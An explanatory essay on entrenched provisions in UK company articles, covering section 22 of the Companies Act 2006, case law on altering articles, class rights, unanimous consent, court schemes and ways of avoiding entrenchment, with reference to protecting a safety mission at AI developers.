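# Entrenched provisions in company articles, and what they could protect at AI developers

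## How company articles are normally changed

An entrenched provision is a rule in a company's constitution that its owners have made harder to change than the rest. Founders use such rules to keep something fixed after new investors arrive, such as a family's right to choose a director or a commitment to a social purpose. Some AI developers have tried to protect a safety mission by similar means. How well these rules work depends on the ordinary law on changing a company's constitution, which in the United Kingdom leaves nearly everything open to change.

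That constitution consists mainly of the articles of association ("the articles"), the registered rules for running the company, which bind both the company and its members. They settle matters such as who appoints the directors, how many votes a share carries and whether a member may sell shares to an outsider. The members are the shareholders or, in a company limited by guarantee (a form that many charities use), the people who have promised a fixed sum towards its debts if it closes. The directors manage the business, and the articles normally delegate "all the powers of the company" to them. Peter Jaffey's *Restraining the Exercise of Corporate Statutory Powers* explains that lawyers usually read that phrase to cover management but not relations between the shareholders.

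Directors must act within the constitution and do what they believe in good faith will promote the company's success. Members owe no general duty of that kind, because their votes are their property and they may use them in their own interests.

Under section 21 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a company may amend its articles by special resolution, which requires at least 75% of the votes cast. If members cast 1,000 votes, 750 in favour pass the change and 251 against defeat it, so anyone who holds more than a quarter of the votes already has a veto. The company must send the amended articles to the registrar of companies within 15 days, and it commits an offence if it does not. A charity must also satisfy charity law when it amends its articles, and no amendment can oblige an existing member of any company to buy more shares or pay in more money unless that member agrees in writing.

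By default, company law lets a large enough majority of shareholders change any of the articles. It does so because articles are a bargain among private owners, who cannot foresee what their business will need and could rarely get every shareholder to agree to a change. Some national constitutions, by contrast, put certain rules beyond the reach of any majority. The best-known "eternity clause", Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, forbids amendments that affect the principles of human dignity and of democratic, federal government.

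The *Companies (Consolidation) Act, 1908* provided that any altered article remained "subject in like manner to alteration by special resolution". Jaffey traces the power to alter articles back to the deeds by which investors ran unincorporated companies, and finds its modern form in the Companies Act of 1856. Under the Act of 1862, a company could change almost nothing in its memorandum, the separate founding document that stated its objects and capital, except to increase the capital. The articles, however, could be altered from the start, and in 1897 Lord Watson described such internal arrangements as "domestic matters" in which creditors and the public had no interest.

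### The power a company cannot give up

What if the owners want a rule that they cannot later undo? English judges refused them early on, and with very little argument. The articles in *Walker v London Tramways* (1879) included a clause on the company's reserve fund which, according to *Secretarial practice*, an old handbook for company secretaries, was by its own terms unalterable. Sir George Jessel, one of the most senior judges in England, dealt with it in a judgment that fills five lines of the law report: "no company could contract itself out of" the power that the statute gave it. A milder restriction fared no better. In *Ayre v Skelsey's Adamant Cement* (1905) the articles required a four-fifths majority for changes, and the judge held that three-quarters was still enough. (Section 22 of the 2006 Act now permits stricter conditions of that sort.)

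Jaffey thinks the judges assumed too much, since none of them asked what the power to change articles was for. He reads Parliament as having meant to give companies a way of changing their articles that they might otherwise have lacked, with no reason to stop shareholders from choosing a stricter procedure. This is a good historical argument, but the courts did not adopt it.

The courts were more relaxed about voting rights. A shareholder with a little over a quarter of the votes can block a change to the articles, so the handbook overstates the matter when it advises that no shareholder is absolutely safe without control of three-quarters. But shareholders do need enough votes to protect themselves, and company lawyers responded by giving some shares more votes than others. In *Bushell v Faith* (1969), a director's shares carried three votes each instead of one on any motion to remove him,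 so a director with a third of the shares could outvote everybody else. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the extra votes even though Parliament had expressly given members the right to remove directors whatever the articles provided.

A majority can abuse its power to alter the articles. The leading case on this is the Court of Appeal's *Allen v Gold Reefs of West Africa Ltd* (1900). The company's articles gave it a lien, a claim it could enforce by selling the shares, over any member's shares that were "not being fully paid". Emilio Zuccani held 27,885 fully paid shares and another 60,000 that were not. He died owing money on the unpaid shares, and his estate could not cover the debt. The company then deleted the words "not being fully paid", which extended the lien to the shares he had paid for. Nobody else held any fully paid shares, so the change hurt only his estate.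 All three judges agreed that the company had the power to make the change, and two held that it bound Zuccani's shares because he had taken them subject to the articles and to the statutory power to alter them.

Lord Lindley, who gave the leading judgment, added the condition that the majority must use the power "bona fide for the benefit of the company as a whole", and courts have repeated it ever since.

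This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, as *Arbuthnott v Bonnyman & Ors* (2015) illustrates. Mr Arbuthnott was a founder of the private equity business Charterhouse and held 8.9% of its shares. In 2011 executives who planned to stay on offered £1,500 a share, or £15.15 million for the whole company. He refused. All the other members then signed a resolution that amended the articles so that he would have to sell. He valued the company at £465 million or more, but he lost the case and was ordered to pay £3.5 million towards the other side's costs.

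The Court of Appeal held that shareholders judge whether a change benefits the company, and a court steps in only if no reasonable person could agree with them. Harm to a minority does not invalidate a change made in good faith, even if the majority intended the harm. The challenger has to prove the case. It counted against Mr Arbuthnott that the founders' original agreement already allowed a forced sale in much the same circumstances. The court accepted that a valid amendment can still amount to unfair treatment of a member under a separate section of the Act. The test protects shareholders from one another but does little to protect a company's purpose. A majority that honestly came to see a founding mission as bad for the company could delete it and still pass the test.

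### Promises not to change the articles

A company might instead promise by contract not to alter an article. In the Chancery Division case *Punt v. Symons & Co., Limited* (1903), the articles gave the managing director, and his executors after his death, the sole right to appoint the directors, and the company had promised him by contract never to alter those articles. After he died, the board called a meeting to alter them. Mr Justice Byrne held that the contract "could not operate to prevent the article being altered", and added that the executors' remedy might be "in damages only".

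The promise has some value, since a company that breaks it may have to pay damages. Noel Hunt had a five-year contract as managing director of Carrier Australasia at £3,000 a year, and the articles let members remove a director only subject to any agreement in force. The company deleted that qualification, voted him off the board and ended his contract. The courts of New South Wales held that the company could change the article but could not rely on the change to dismiss him. In *Carrier Australasia Limited v Hunt* (1939), the four judges of the High Court of Australia split evenly, so the ruling in Hunt's favour stood. One of them, Mr Justice Evatt, relied on Lord Lindley's remark in *Allen* that "a company cannot break its contracts by altering its articles".

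The House of Lords took a similar view in 1940 in *Southern Foundries v Shirlaw*, where it treated damages, not an injunction (a court order forbidding the change), as the remedy. But in *British Murac Syndicate v Alperton Rubber* (1915), a judge forbade a company to call a meeting to delete a shareholder's right to appoint two directors. Jaffey doubts that anyone can reconcile the reasoning of all these judgments.

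The difference between the two remedies matters a great deal for a protected purpose. Lost salary is easy to calculate, but it is much harder to say what sum would compensate anyone for a company's decision to drop its mission, or who would be entitled to the money.

### Binding the shareholders instead

The House of Lords found a way round part of the problem in *Russell v Northern Bank Development Corporation* (1992). Four executives of Tyrone Brick, a Northern Irish company, held 20 shares each, and the bank's development arm held 120. The five shareholders and the company signed an agreement that the company would create no more share capital unless all of them consented. When the company later proposed a large increase, Russell, one of the executives, asked the courts to uphold the agreement.

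Lord Jauncey, with whom the other four judges agreed, treated the clause as two separate promises. The company's promise was ineffective because a company cannot give up a statutory power by contract. The shareholders' promise to one another was valid because shareholders are free to agree how they will use their own votes. *Russell* dealt with the power to increase capital, but Lord Jauncey stated the same rule for altering articles.

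Jaffey asks why the statute should stop a company from accepting a restriction on changing its articles when all of its shareholders may accept the same restriction. He points out that in a company with a few long-standing shareholders, a voting agreement blocks change almost as well as an unalterable article would. The distinction also troubles lenders, who often want the borrower itself to promise not to alter its constitution.

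The main difference between articles and a shareholders' agreement appears when shares change hands. In *Welton v Saffery* (1897) Lord Davey explained that contracts between shareholders create only "personal obligations", which do not bind later buyers of the shares, new shareholders, or existing shareholders who never agreed. Companies deal with this by refusing to register a buyer who has not signed up to the agreement, but this works only if everyone required to sign does so. In the High Court case *Jusan Technologies Limited v Uconinvest LLC* (2025), the articles required a buyer to enter into a deed joining the shareholders' agreement before registration. Uconinvest, which was buying more than 12 million shares, signed the deed. Another shareholder whose signature was also needed did not, and the company registered Uconinvest anyway. The judge held that Uconinvest was not bound by the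 agreement, and the company sought a court order removing Uconinvest from its register.

A voting agreement therefore suits a small company whose owners know each other, but is much less suitable for one that expects to raise money repeatedly from strangers, because each new investor has to sign it.

### Class rights

A company can divide its shares into classes and attach particular rights to one of them, such as a larger dividend or the power to appoint a director. These rights pass to whoever acquires the shares. Under section 630 of the 2006 Act, the company can vary them only in the way its articles provide or, if the articles make no provision, with the consent of the class. The class can consent either through written agreement from the holders of three-quarters of its shares by nominal value (the face value of the shares) or by passing a special resolution at a separate meeting.

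Suppose a company has 990 ordinary shares and ten founder's shares, each with one vote, and the founder's shares carry the right to appoint one director. If the founder holds all ten, the ordinary shareholders cannot abolish that right without the founder's agreement, even though they have 99% of the votes, far more than a special resolution needs. But if the founder has given nine of the shares to nine former colleagues, the right can be abolished over the founder's objection if eight of the ten holders agree. Class rights protect a class from other shareholders but do not protect its members from one another, which is one reason why British companies that appoint a guardian for their purpose often give it a single special share.

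The courts have interpreted "class" broadly. In *Cumbrian Newspapers v Cumberland and Westmorland Herald* (1986), the articles gave one named shareholder a right to appoint a director without creating a separate kind of share. Mr Justice Scott treated the right as a class right, so the other members could not remove it by an ordinary alteration of the articles.

The courts have taken a narrow view of what counts as varying a class's rights. In *White v Bristol Aeroplane* (1953), the company proposed to issue bonus shares that would shrink one class's proportion of the total vote. The Court of Appeal held that this did not affect the class's rights, because its members would keep the same number of votes and only the value of those votes would fall. A shareholder who relies on a plain 25% veto can also lose it through a share issue, without any amendment to the articles. In *Tianrui (International)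 Holding Company Ltd v China Shanshui Cement Group Ltd*, a Privy Council appeal from the Cayman Islands, a shareholder alleged that the directors had issued new shares to push its stake below 25% and so end its power to block resolutions.

How much protection an entrenched rule gives depends on who can still change it and whether the people it was meant to restrain can avoid it without changing it. Members may be able to change it by a bigger majority, a class vote or unanimous agreement, or a court may be able to change it by order. The people it was meant to restrain may be able to avoid it by issuing shares, or by moving the business into another company whose articles never contained the rule.

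## Section 22 of the UK Companies Act 2006

For more than a century after *Walker v London Tramways*, a British company could not make its articles harder to change than statute required. Parliament lifted that ban in section 22 of the *Companies Act 2006*, which has governed entrenched provisions since 1 October 2009. Ministers have never brought the second of the section's four subsections into force.

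### What the section allows

Subsection (1) permits a company's articles to contain a "provision for entrenchment", which lets members amend or repeal specified articles only on conditions, or by procedures, "more restrictive than those applicable in the case of a special resolution". Under this wide definition, a company could raise the majority from 75% to 90%, require the same vote at two meetings a year apart, or make any change depend on somebody's consent. *Entrenchment Provisions in Articles of Association*, by the English law firm Myerson, gives the examples of consent from a third party and approval by a particular class of shareholder.

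Section 22 allows a company to entrench "specified" provisions of its articles, so an entrenching article is safest if it lists itself among the provisions it protects. Suppose article 4 sets out a company's purpose, and article 5 requires a 95% vote to change article 4. If article 5 does not also cover itself, holders of three-quarters of the votes could try to delete article 5 by one special resolution and then article 4 by another.

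Subsection (2) would let a company entrench a rule only in its original articles or by a later amendment to which every member agrees. Ministers did not bring this subsection into force with the rest of section 22.

Under subsections (3) and (4), all the members acting together can amend any entrenched rule, as can a court or other authority with power to alter the company's articles. The government therefore concluded, in its official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, that a company formed under the Act cannot declare an article permanently unalterable.

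### What the public register shows

People buying a company's shares or lending it money will want to know if some of its articles are harder to change than usual. Section 23 therefore requires a company to notify the registrar of companies if its articles contain a provision for entrenchment when it is formed, or if it later adds or removes one. The company must also notify the registrar when a court restricts its power to amend its articles, as a court may do after finding that a majority has treated a minority unfairly. A court can also remove the power entirely, which the members cannot do.

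A new company gives this notice on its registration form, where Companies House, the agency that keeps the register, calls articles of this kind "restricted". An existing company uses a separate form, Companies House's *Notice of restriction on the company's articles* (2026). The form records whether the restriction came from the company or from a court or other authority, but not which article is protected or what it would take to change it, so anyone who wants those details must read the articles.

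Section 24 requires a company with an entrenched article to send a statement of compliance with each later amendment to its articles. The statement certifies that the company made the change in accordance with its articles and any relevant court order. As worded, the section applies even to amendments that leave the entrenched article unchanged. A director, the company secretary or certain others, such as a liquidator, can sign the Companies House form.

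These duties do more to inform outsiders than to enforce the entrenched rule. Section 24 allows the registrar to treat the statement as sufficient evidence that the company followed its rules. If directors wrongly certified that the members had met a 95% requirement, the register could show the new text as if it were valid, and a member who objected would have to go to court. On the face of the Act, an entrenched rule does not depend on the section 23 notice, so a company that forgets to file one keeps the protection.

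### Unalterable clauses in old memoranda

Companies formed before October 2009 had a stronger option. The power that overrode the unalterable article in *Walker* applied to a company's articles, but section 17(2)(b) of the Companies Act 1985 allowed a company to put a rule in its memorandum and declare that nobody could alter it. For instance, a company formed in 1995 to run a nature reserve could have stated in its memorandum that it would never sell the land and that its members could not change that clause by any resolution.

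The 2006 Act ended this practice by reducing the memorandum to a short record that the founders intended to form a company. Under section 28, everything else in an old memorandum became part of the company's articles on 1 October 2009, and any entrenched clauses stayed entrenched.

Without a further rule, that move would have weakened the old clauses. The nature reserve's promise would have become an ordinary entrenched article, which the members could have deleted by unanimous agreement under section 22(3). The government prevented this in the *Companies Act 2006 (Commencement No. 8, Transitional Provisions and Savings) Order* (2008), which also set the date this part of the Act took effect.

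Under paragraph 4 of Schedule 2 to the order, members cannot use a special resolution to change an old clause of this kind if a special resolution could not have changed it immediately before 1 October 2009. The same rule applies to changes made by the agreement of all the members. The paragraph expressly includes provisions that came from the memorandum.

The two limits apply separately, so what the members of each old company can change depends on what they could have changed on 30 September 2009. If they could then have changed a clause by unanimous agreement but not by special resolution, they can still change it by unanimous agreement. If the old law prevented the nature reserve's members from changing their clause by either method, they still cannot use either. Paragraph 4 does not affect the courts' powers.

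The government applied the same rule to companies whose applications were still pending on 1 October. The Department for Business, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Companies Act 2006 (Commencement No. 8, Transitional Provisions* (2008) confirms that the registrar would register those companies under the old law.

In August 2010 the company law committees of the Law Society and the City of London Law Society sent the government a list of problems with the new Act. One concerned the statement about the company's registered office in every old memorandum. Members could not amend that statement before October 2009, so on a cautious reading of paragraph 4 a company had to keep it in its articles permanently. The committees doubted that anyone had intended this and noted that companies were not acting as if they had to.

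The committees also reported that some lawyers were unsure whether a company that adopted a complete new set of articles thereby removed the clauses inherited from its memorandum. They assumed that it did, except where a clause had been unalterable. Anyone checking whether an old company has an unalterable clause should therefore read its original memorandum as well as its latest articles.

No founder can obtain this protection today. If a company formed in November 2009 copied the nature reserve's clause word for word into its articles, all its members could agree to delete it. Section 22 lets a company set stricter conditions for a change, but a flat ban sets no condition that anyone could meet. A court might therefore decide that the ban was not a valid provision for entrenchment, in which case a special resolution would be enough to remove it.

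### Why subsection (2) never came into force

Subsection (2) requires everybody's agreement at the start, which prevents a temporary majority from giving itself a permanent advantage. Without it, a shareholder with 80% of the votes could pass an article that gives it the right to choose the chair, and add that only a 95% vote can remove the right. It could then sell most of its shares, keep 6%, and still block the right's removal.

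Ministers originally planned to bring all of section 22 into force on 1 October 2009. The 2008 commencement order listed sections 18 to 28 for that date, and the department's memorandum did not include section 22(2) among the few parts of the Act that would start later.

The difficulty came from class rights. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Companies Act 2006 and Limited Liability Partnerships* (2009) records an unattributed suggestion that the definition of entrenchment might also cover ordinary rules about these rights.

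Suppose a start-up has 40 shareholders, 25 of them current or former employees with a few shares each. It wants to sell a new class of preference shares to an investor, who wants an article that prevents any change to the rights of those shares unless the holders of three-quarters of them consent. That consent is a condition on top of a special resolution, so it fits the wording of section 22(1). The start-up would then need all 40 shareholders to agree to add the article, so one former employee who refused or did not reply could stop the investment.

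Under the Act's separate chapter on class rights, a company that inserts or changes an article on how to vary a class's existing rights must get the consent of that class, but not of every other member. Section 22(2) would have required every member to agree to the same article.

The overlap mattered more because the chapter on class rights was due to start on the same day. The law firm Gibson Dunn noted that this chapter would extend the statutory rules on varying class rights to members of companies without share capital, such as companies limited by guarantee.

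The department made amending regulations on 9 September 2009 and laid them before Parliament the next day. The relevant part of the *Companies Act 2006 and Limited Liability Partnerships (Transitional Provisions and Savings) (Amendment)* (2009) regulations took effect on 30 September and removed section 22(2) from the commencement order one day before the subsection would have come into force. The department had first sent a paper to interested parties and to the members of an advisory group on the Act. It received two replies, and both agreed with postponement.

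The official commencement note to section 22 also cites the *Companies Act 2006 (Part 35) (Consequential Amendments, Transitional Provisions and Savings) Order* (2009), which replaced a different group of transitional paragraphs and did not affect the postponement.

The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills promised to "consider and consult further". By August 2010 it had held a public consultation on section 22, including its relationship with class rights, and was considering what to do next. Because of this, the two law societies' committees made no detailed comment on the section in their list of problems, but they gave it a high priority. They warned that a significant number of companies would suffer if ministers brought subsection (2) into force unchanged. Companies would have to pay for legal advice, and any that adopted a practice a court later rejected could face serious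 litigation. The committees called their priority ratings a "best guess" from experience, so they had not counted the companies at risk.

Two years later, the British Private Equity and Venture Capital Association, whose members included more than 250 investment firms, was still "unclear as to the current status" of section 22 (BVCA, 2012). It told this to the Cabinet Office, which was collecting complaints about red tape, and predicted considerable costs if subsection (2) came into force unchanged. This was hardly independent evidence, since the association was endorsing the committees' submission and attached a copy, but it did show real confusion among specialists who draft articles for a living.

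The government has not resolved the question. The official text of the *Companies Act 2006*, revised to August 2025, still lists section 22 as only "partly in force". By December 2026, more than 17 years after postponing subsection (2), ministers had made no order to bring it into force. Parliament could probably remove the overlap by adding one line that excludes class rights from the definition of entrenchment.

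The postponement also solved only part of the problem, because sections 23 and 24 are in force and rely on the same wide definition. If an ordinary article on varying class rights counts as a provision for entrenchment, the company ought to notify the registrar of it and file a statement of compliance with each later amendment. Myerson notes that such an article could, on the surface, be an entrenched provision.

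### Creating an entrenched rule by special resolution

Because section 22(2) is not in force, a company can add an entrenched rule to its articles by special resolution. Section 21 lets members amend the articles in that way, section 22(1) lets the articles contain a provision for entrenchment, and no rule now in force sets a stricter requirement for adding one. Myerson takes the same view.

As a result, three-quarters of the votes can create a rule that the same three-quarters cannot later remove. This is useful to a company if its owners decide only after several years that its purpose needs protection, when it already has dozens of shareholders and cannot realistically get a signature from each of them. It also exposes small shareholders to the abuse that subsection (2) would have prevented. They must rely mainly on general safeguards, namely the rule in *Allen* that the majority must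 act in good faith for the benefit of the company and the right to complain to a court of unfair treatment.

Suppose a company has 100 shares, each carrying one vote. Its founders hold 60, a charity that supports the company's purpose holds ten, and six investment funds hold five each. The founders and the charity want to entrench the article that states the purpose. Together they have 70 votes, five short of the 75 they need. If one fund joins them, the resolution passes even if the other five funds vote against it. Under subsection (2), they would need all six funds to agree.

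Relying on the present position carries some risk. The subsection is still part of the Act, so a minister could bring it into force by order, without a new Act of Parliament. Its wording deals with how companies may make an entrenched rule, which suggests that it would not undo existing ones, but its effect on them would depend on the terms of the order. A company that can easily get unanimous agreement therefore has good reason to do so.

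A rule is easiest to entrench at formation, when the founders may be the only members. Investors who arrive later buy their shares on those terms. They can refuse to invest unless the company removes the rule, but to remove it the company must meet the rule's own conditions or get all its members to agree.

### A percentage or a named guardian

To see what the condition should be, suppose the founders in the example above have lost interest in the purpose and want to delete it, and the investors agree. The founders hold 60 shares, the investors 30 between them and the charity ten.

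Under the ordinary 75% rule, the charity loses. The founders and investors have 90 of the 100 votes, well above the 75 they need.

If the company has entrenched the purpose with a 95% rule, the charity can block the change, because the other members' 90 votes are five short. But if the rule counts only votes cast, as the rule for special resolutions does, the charity has to vote, because otherwise those 90 votes would be 100% of the votes cast. The drafter can avoid this by requiring 95% of all the votes that members are entitled to cast.

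The company then issues 200 new shares to the investors. Of the 300 shares, the founders now hold 60, the investors hold 230 and the charity still has ten. The founders and investors together have 290 of the 300 votes, or 96.7%, so they can delete the purpose without amending or breaking the 95% rule.

The charity in fact lost its veto halfway through the share issue. Once there were 200 shares, the other members held 190 of them, which is exactly 95%. In general, a member with a fixed number of shares can be outvoted once the total number of shares reaches its own holding divided by the fraction of votes that the majority does not need. For ten shares and a 95% rule, that is 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200. A higher percentage delays the result but does not prevent it:

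| Majority needed to change the purpose | Can the charity block a change when there are 100 shares? | Total shares at which the others can outvote it |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | No | Already outvoted |
| 90% | No | Already outvoted |
| 95% | Yes | 200 |
| 98% | Yes | 500 |
| 99% | Yes | 1,000 |

A simple majority of votes, rather than 95%, is enough to authorise the directors to issue the shares. The charity would normally have a right to be offered its proportion of any new shares sold for cash, here 20 of the 200. But it would have to pay for them, and a special resolution can remove the right. The founders and investors, with 90% of the votes, can therefore have the shares issued and then make the change that the 95% rule now blocks.

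The company could instead entrench the purpose with an article that names the charity and lets members amend the purpose, or the article itself, only by special resolution and with the charity's written consent. After the share issue, the founders and investors still have 96.7% of the votes, but without the charity's consent their amendment fails. It would also fail if the company issued 200,000 shares.

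The charity should still keep at least one share, because section 22(3) lets the members override any entrenched rule by unanimous agreement. If the charity sold all its shares, the remaining members could do this without its consent.

A named shareholder's right to veto changes to the articles might also be protected as a class right. In *Cumbrian Newspapers*, the judge treated a named shareholder's right to appoint a director as a class right.

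Extra votes are another possibility. *Entrenching Provisions in the Articles*, in the *Business Law Review*, considers combining entrenchment with weighted votes, class rights and shareholders' agreements to protect minority shareholders. In this example, the company could give each of the charity's ten shares 30 votes on any proposal to change the purpose. After the share issue, the charity would have 300 votes against the other members' 290 and could block a special resolution. But if the others came to hold 900 shares, they would have 900 of 1,200 votes, exactly 75%, and the charity would lose its veto again. Extra votes work permanently only if the company adjusts their number as it issues shares, for example by guaranteeing the charity more than a quarter of the votes on that question.

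Requiring a named charity's consent is simpler, but the drafter has to provide for the charity closing down or merging, since otherwise there may be nobody left to give consent, or some doubt about who can. Investors may also worry that the charity will refuse a sensible change or ask for money in return for agreeing. If the article does not set out when the charity should consent, its trustees decide, so whoever can appoint or replace them has a good deal of influence over the company's purpose.

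## How an entrenched article can still be changed or avoided

Under section 22, even a well-drafted entrenched article can be changed if all the members agree or a court orders it. Owners who can get neither may still be able to move the business somewhere the article doesn't apply, or buy out the member who is defending it.

### Agreement of all the members

Members can give unanimous consent formally, by voting at a meeting or signing a written resolution, or informally. In *Re Duomatic* (1969) Mr Justice Buckley held that if all the shareholders entitled to attend and vote assent to something a general meeting could do, their assent is "as binding as a resolution in general meeting would be". Courts in Australia, Bermuda and the British Virgin Islands also recognise the principle, according to Latham & Watkins' *So Say We All* (2020).

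In *Cane v Jones* (1980), the Chancery Division held that shareholders had amended their company's articles by unanimous agreement, without a meeting or written resolution. Two branches of a family each held half the shares in Kingsway Petrol Station Ltd, whose articles gave the chairman a casting vote at shareholders' meetings. In March 1967 all the shareholders agreed that he should not have one. When the family later reached deadlock, one side tried to use the casting vote, but the judge held that the 1967 agreement had removed it.

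Members can even do this without noticing. The High Court's *Jeremy Sinclair Clarke & Anor v Yasmin Azim Lakha & Ors* (2024) concerned a company with four shares that managed a courtyard between four office units. Its articles said that the board appointed new directors, but in the late 1980s each shareholder had appointed one, and the judge found that this conduct had changed the articles. Keystone Law's *Can a company's articles of association be amended by conduct* points out that anyone who bought shares after 1990 would have been wrong to believe the written articles. An entrenched article could presumably disappear in the same way if every member, including its guardian, knowingly ignored it for long enough. A guardian that sees a breach should therefore object in writing, even if it does not want to go to court.

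The members' informal consent has limits. In *Ciban Management Corporation v Citco (BVI) Ltd and another* (2020), the Privy Council confirmed that the members must really have consented, that the transaction must be honest, and that it must not endanger the company's solvency or cause loss to its creditors. A vague understanding is not enough either. In *Fang Ankong and another v Green Elite Ltd* (2025), two shareholders had agreed that a company existed to reward three employees but had never settled the terms. The Privy Council held that they had not authorised a director to pay out HK$150 million from the sale of the company's shares in another business. On this reasoning, members do not repeal a founding mission merely because they all feel it is out of date.

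In a company with many members, a single member can keep an entrenched article in place by refusing to agree to a change or by not responding. Willans' *Duomatic principle throws shareholder consent under spotlight* describes *Randhawa v Turpin*, a 2017 Court of Appeal case in which the holder of 75% of the shares had agreed to a decision but the registered holder of the other 25% was a company that no longer existed. The Duomatic principle, which requires every shareholder's consent, did not apply because nobody could consent for that 25%.

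Section 22(3) requires the agreement of "all the members", but the *Duomatic* principle requires only that of members entitled to vote. If a guardian's share carries no vote, the other members may argue that they can agree to a change without the guardian, so the drafter should give the share a vote on any change to the protected article. The guardian must also be independent. In *Ciban* the judges accepted the consent of a company's ultimate owner in place of the lawyer who held the shares for him, so a share that a friend holds on a founder's behalf protects very little.

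### Companies with one member

If a company has only one member, that member's decision counts as unanimous consent. The member could therefore quickly delete an article even if changing it required a 99% vote or the written consent of an outside charity. Every wholly owned subsidiary is in this position, including the AI developer DeepMind.

This problem arose when Scotland created a state investment bank. The *Scottish National Investment Bank Act 2020* required the Scottish Ministers to set up a public company with themselves as its only member. The Act also dictated much of the content of the articles, including the bank's net-zero vision and a ban on borrowing from anyone except the ministers. Under section 31, the company can change those provisions only by special resolution, and only after the Scottish Parliament has approved a draft.

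That lock alone would not have stopped the ministers, as the only member, from relying on section 22(3)(a) to change the articles without asking Parliament. The UK government therefore made *The Scottish National Investment Bank Act 2020 (Consequential Provision) Order 2020* (2020), which prevents anyone from relying on that subsection to amend the bank's locked articles. The order did not change the courts' powers.

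Private founders cannot expect the government to make an order for them, but they can add a second member by issuing one share to a guardian who will neither sell it nor sign whatever the majority proposes. This costs little, although a parent company will lose some of the legal exemptions for wholly owned groups.

### Changes ordered by a court

A member who thinks that a company's affairs have been run in an unfairly prejudicial way can ask a court for a remedy under section 996. The court may make whatever order it thinks fit, and the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006) on section 999 assume that such an order can itself amend the articles. An investor who bought shares when the entrenched rule was already on the public register would find it hard to argue that the rule is unfair. A guardian is more likely to complain, but the usual remedy is an order that the majority buy the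 complaining member's shares, which would remove the guardian from the company. The guardian would do better to ask for an order that bars changes to the articles without the court's permission.

The second route is a scheme of arrangement, which Part 26 of the *Companies Act 2006* allows a company to make with its members or any class of them. Each class votes separately, and the scheme needs the support of a majority in number of those voting, who must together hold at least 75% of the value voted. The court then decides whether to approve it.

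In 2021 the High Court approved a scheme of arrangement that removed the strongest kind of entrenched clause, an old memorandum provision that the members had no power to change. Credo Care, a fostering agency for disabled children formed in 2000, had a memorandum and articles that barred it from paying profits to its members. The memorandum also prohibited any amendment that would end the company's not-for-profit status. According to Stevens & Bolton's *Can a scheme of arrangement remove entrenched provisions*, the company's two members had passed a special resolution to delete the restrictions, but it was probably ineffective. They then proposed the scheme. Both members supported the change, and the company had never received funding or taken on liabilities because of the restrictions.

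Credo Care had no dissenting member, so the case does not settle what would happen if a guardian objected. Stevens & Bolton suggest that a dissenter might argue that the court should not intervene where the company could change the article by another procedure. Drafters therefore have a reason to avoid banning changes outright. If the article allows changes "only with the charity's consent", the charity can tell the court that a proper procedure exists and that the majority has not followed it. A guardian with its own class of share has a stronger defence, because a scheme cannot override a class that votes against it.

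A restructuring plan can change an entrenched article. Parliament introduced these plans in *Arrangements and Reconstructions for Companies in Financial Difficulty* (2020), a schedule that became Part 26A of the Companies Act. The company must have, or be likely to have, financial difficulties that may affect its ability to carry on business, and the plan must aim to reduce or deal with them. A company that loses money every year and depends on its next round of investment could plausibly qualify. If the new investor refuses to pay while a guardian holds a veto, the plan could include removing the veto.

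*Re Hurricane Energy plc* (2021), a digest by R3, the insolvency profession's trade body, sets out the two conditions for overriding a class that votes against a restructuring plan. Members of that class must be no worse off under the plan than in the most likely alternative, and another class with a real economic interest in that alternative must have approved the plan by 75% in value. The judge refused to approve Hurricane's plan because the shareholders who opposed it had a realistic prospect of doing better without it.

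A guardian whose share carries no claim on profits could not make that argument, because the test is mostly about money. The court can also leave a class out of the vote if none of its members has a genuine economic interest in the company. In a case about the care provider Lifeways, the High Court left out some minority shareholders for a different reason. The judge found that the plans would affect neither the terms nor the economic value of their rights (quoted in Reorg, 2023). A plan that deleted the guardian's veto would change the terms of its rights, so the guardian could at least argue that this reason did not apply. The court also has discretion to refuse to approve a plan. The guardian could gain a financial interest by lending the company money, but it could then lose that money.

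### Selling the business or moving it elsewhere

An article binds the company that adopted it and does not apply to a new owner of that company's business. Suppose the company in the last section, where a named charity can veto any change of purpose, sells its whole business, including its staff, patents and software, for cash. The purpose stays in the articles unchanged, but the company has only the cash left to pursue it with.

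The law does little to prevent this. In *Ciban*, the British Virgin Islands statute required a members' resolution before a company sold more than half its assets outside the normal course of business. The UK has no general rule of that sort, so the directors can usually agree the sale themselves. Sections 190 to 196 of the *Companies Act 2006* do require the members' approval for large property deals with the company's own directors or people connected with them, but a simple majority can give it. (Delaware does require a vote on most sales of a whole business, but there a merger can remove a protected clause.)

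If the article restricts such sales, a member can ask a court to stop one, but only before the company signs a binding contract. Afterwards, section 40 protects a buyer who dealt in good faith, and the buyer does not lose that protection just because it knew the directors were exceeding their powers. The directors may have to compensate the company, but the company does not get the business back.

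The drafter can require the guardian's consent to any sale of the main business. The clause should also cover exclusive licences and, for a company whose main asset is software, any licence that hands over a complete copy. Otherwise, an AI developer could keep its model and give another company everything needed to run it. The drawback is that the company must also seek consent for many ordinary deals. Banks will want the guardian's agreement before they lend against the same assets, and the guardian could ask for money in return for its consent. A value threshold reduces the number of requests, though directors can then split one large sale into several small ones.

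Moving the work to a subsidiary is easier still. A subsidiary is a separate legal person with its own articles, and its parent's directors normally decide how to vote the parent's shares in it. They could start new projects in a subsidiary that has no stated purpose and then sell shares in it to outsiders. To prevent this, the parent's articles can require its directors to give every subsidiary the same protected article and to get the guardian's consent before a subsidiary issues shares to anyone else. The guardian also needs a share in each important subsidiary, because otherwise the parent is the only member and can repeal the copied article.

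It is harder to stop the work from moving up to a parent company. The shareholders can exchange their shares for shares in a new holding company, which then hires the staff and funds the new projects. The old company's articles do not bind the holding company. But they can forbid the old company to register a share transfer to any corporate buyer that has not adopted the same rule and given the guardian the same rights. This makes the shares harder to sell, so investors will probably pay less for them.

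### Buying out the member who objects

Once a buyer owns every share, it is the only member and can delete any provision in the articles. An owner who wants to remove an entrenched rule may therefore find it easier to buy out the member protecting it.

One method is a drag-along clause, which lets a majority who accept an offer for the company force the rest to sell on the same terms. The company may have had one from the start, or the majority may add one later, as it did against Mr Arbuthnott. Orrick's *Corporate Alert* (2018) discusses a similar dispute over Staray Capital, a British Virgin Islands company, and concludes that a majority can add a drag-along or compulsory redemption clause without the minority's consent. Orrick advises minority shareholders to obtain a veto in a shareholders' agreement. For a guardian, it is more useful if the articles exempt its share from every compulsory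 transfer and entrench that exemption, since later investors will not have signed the agreement.

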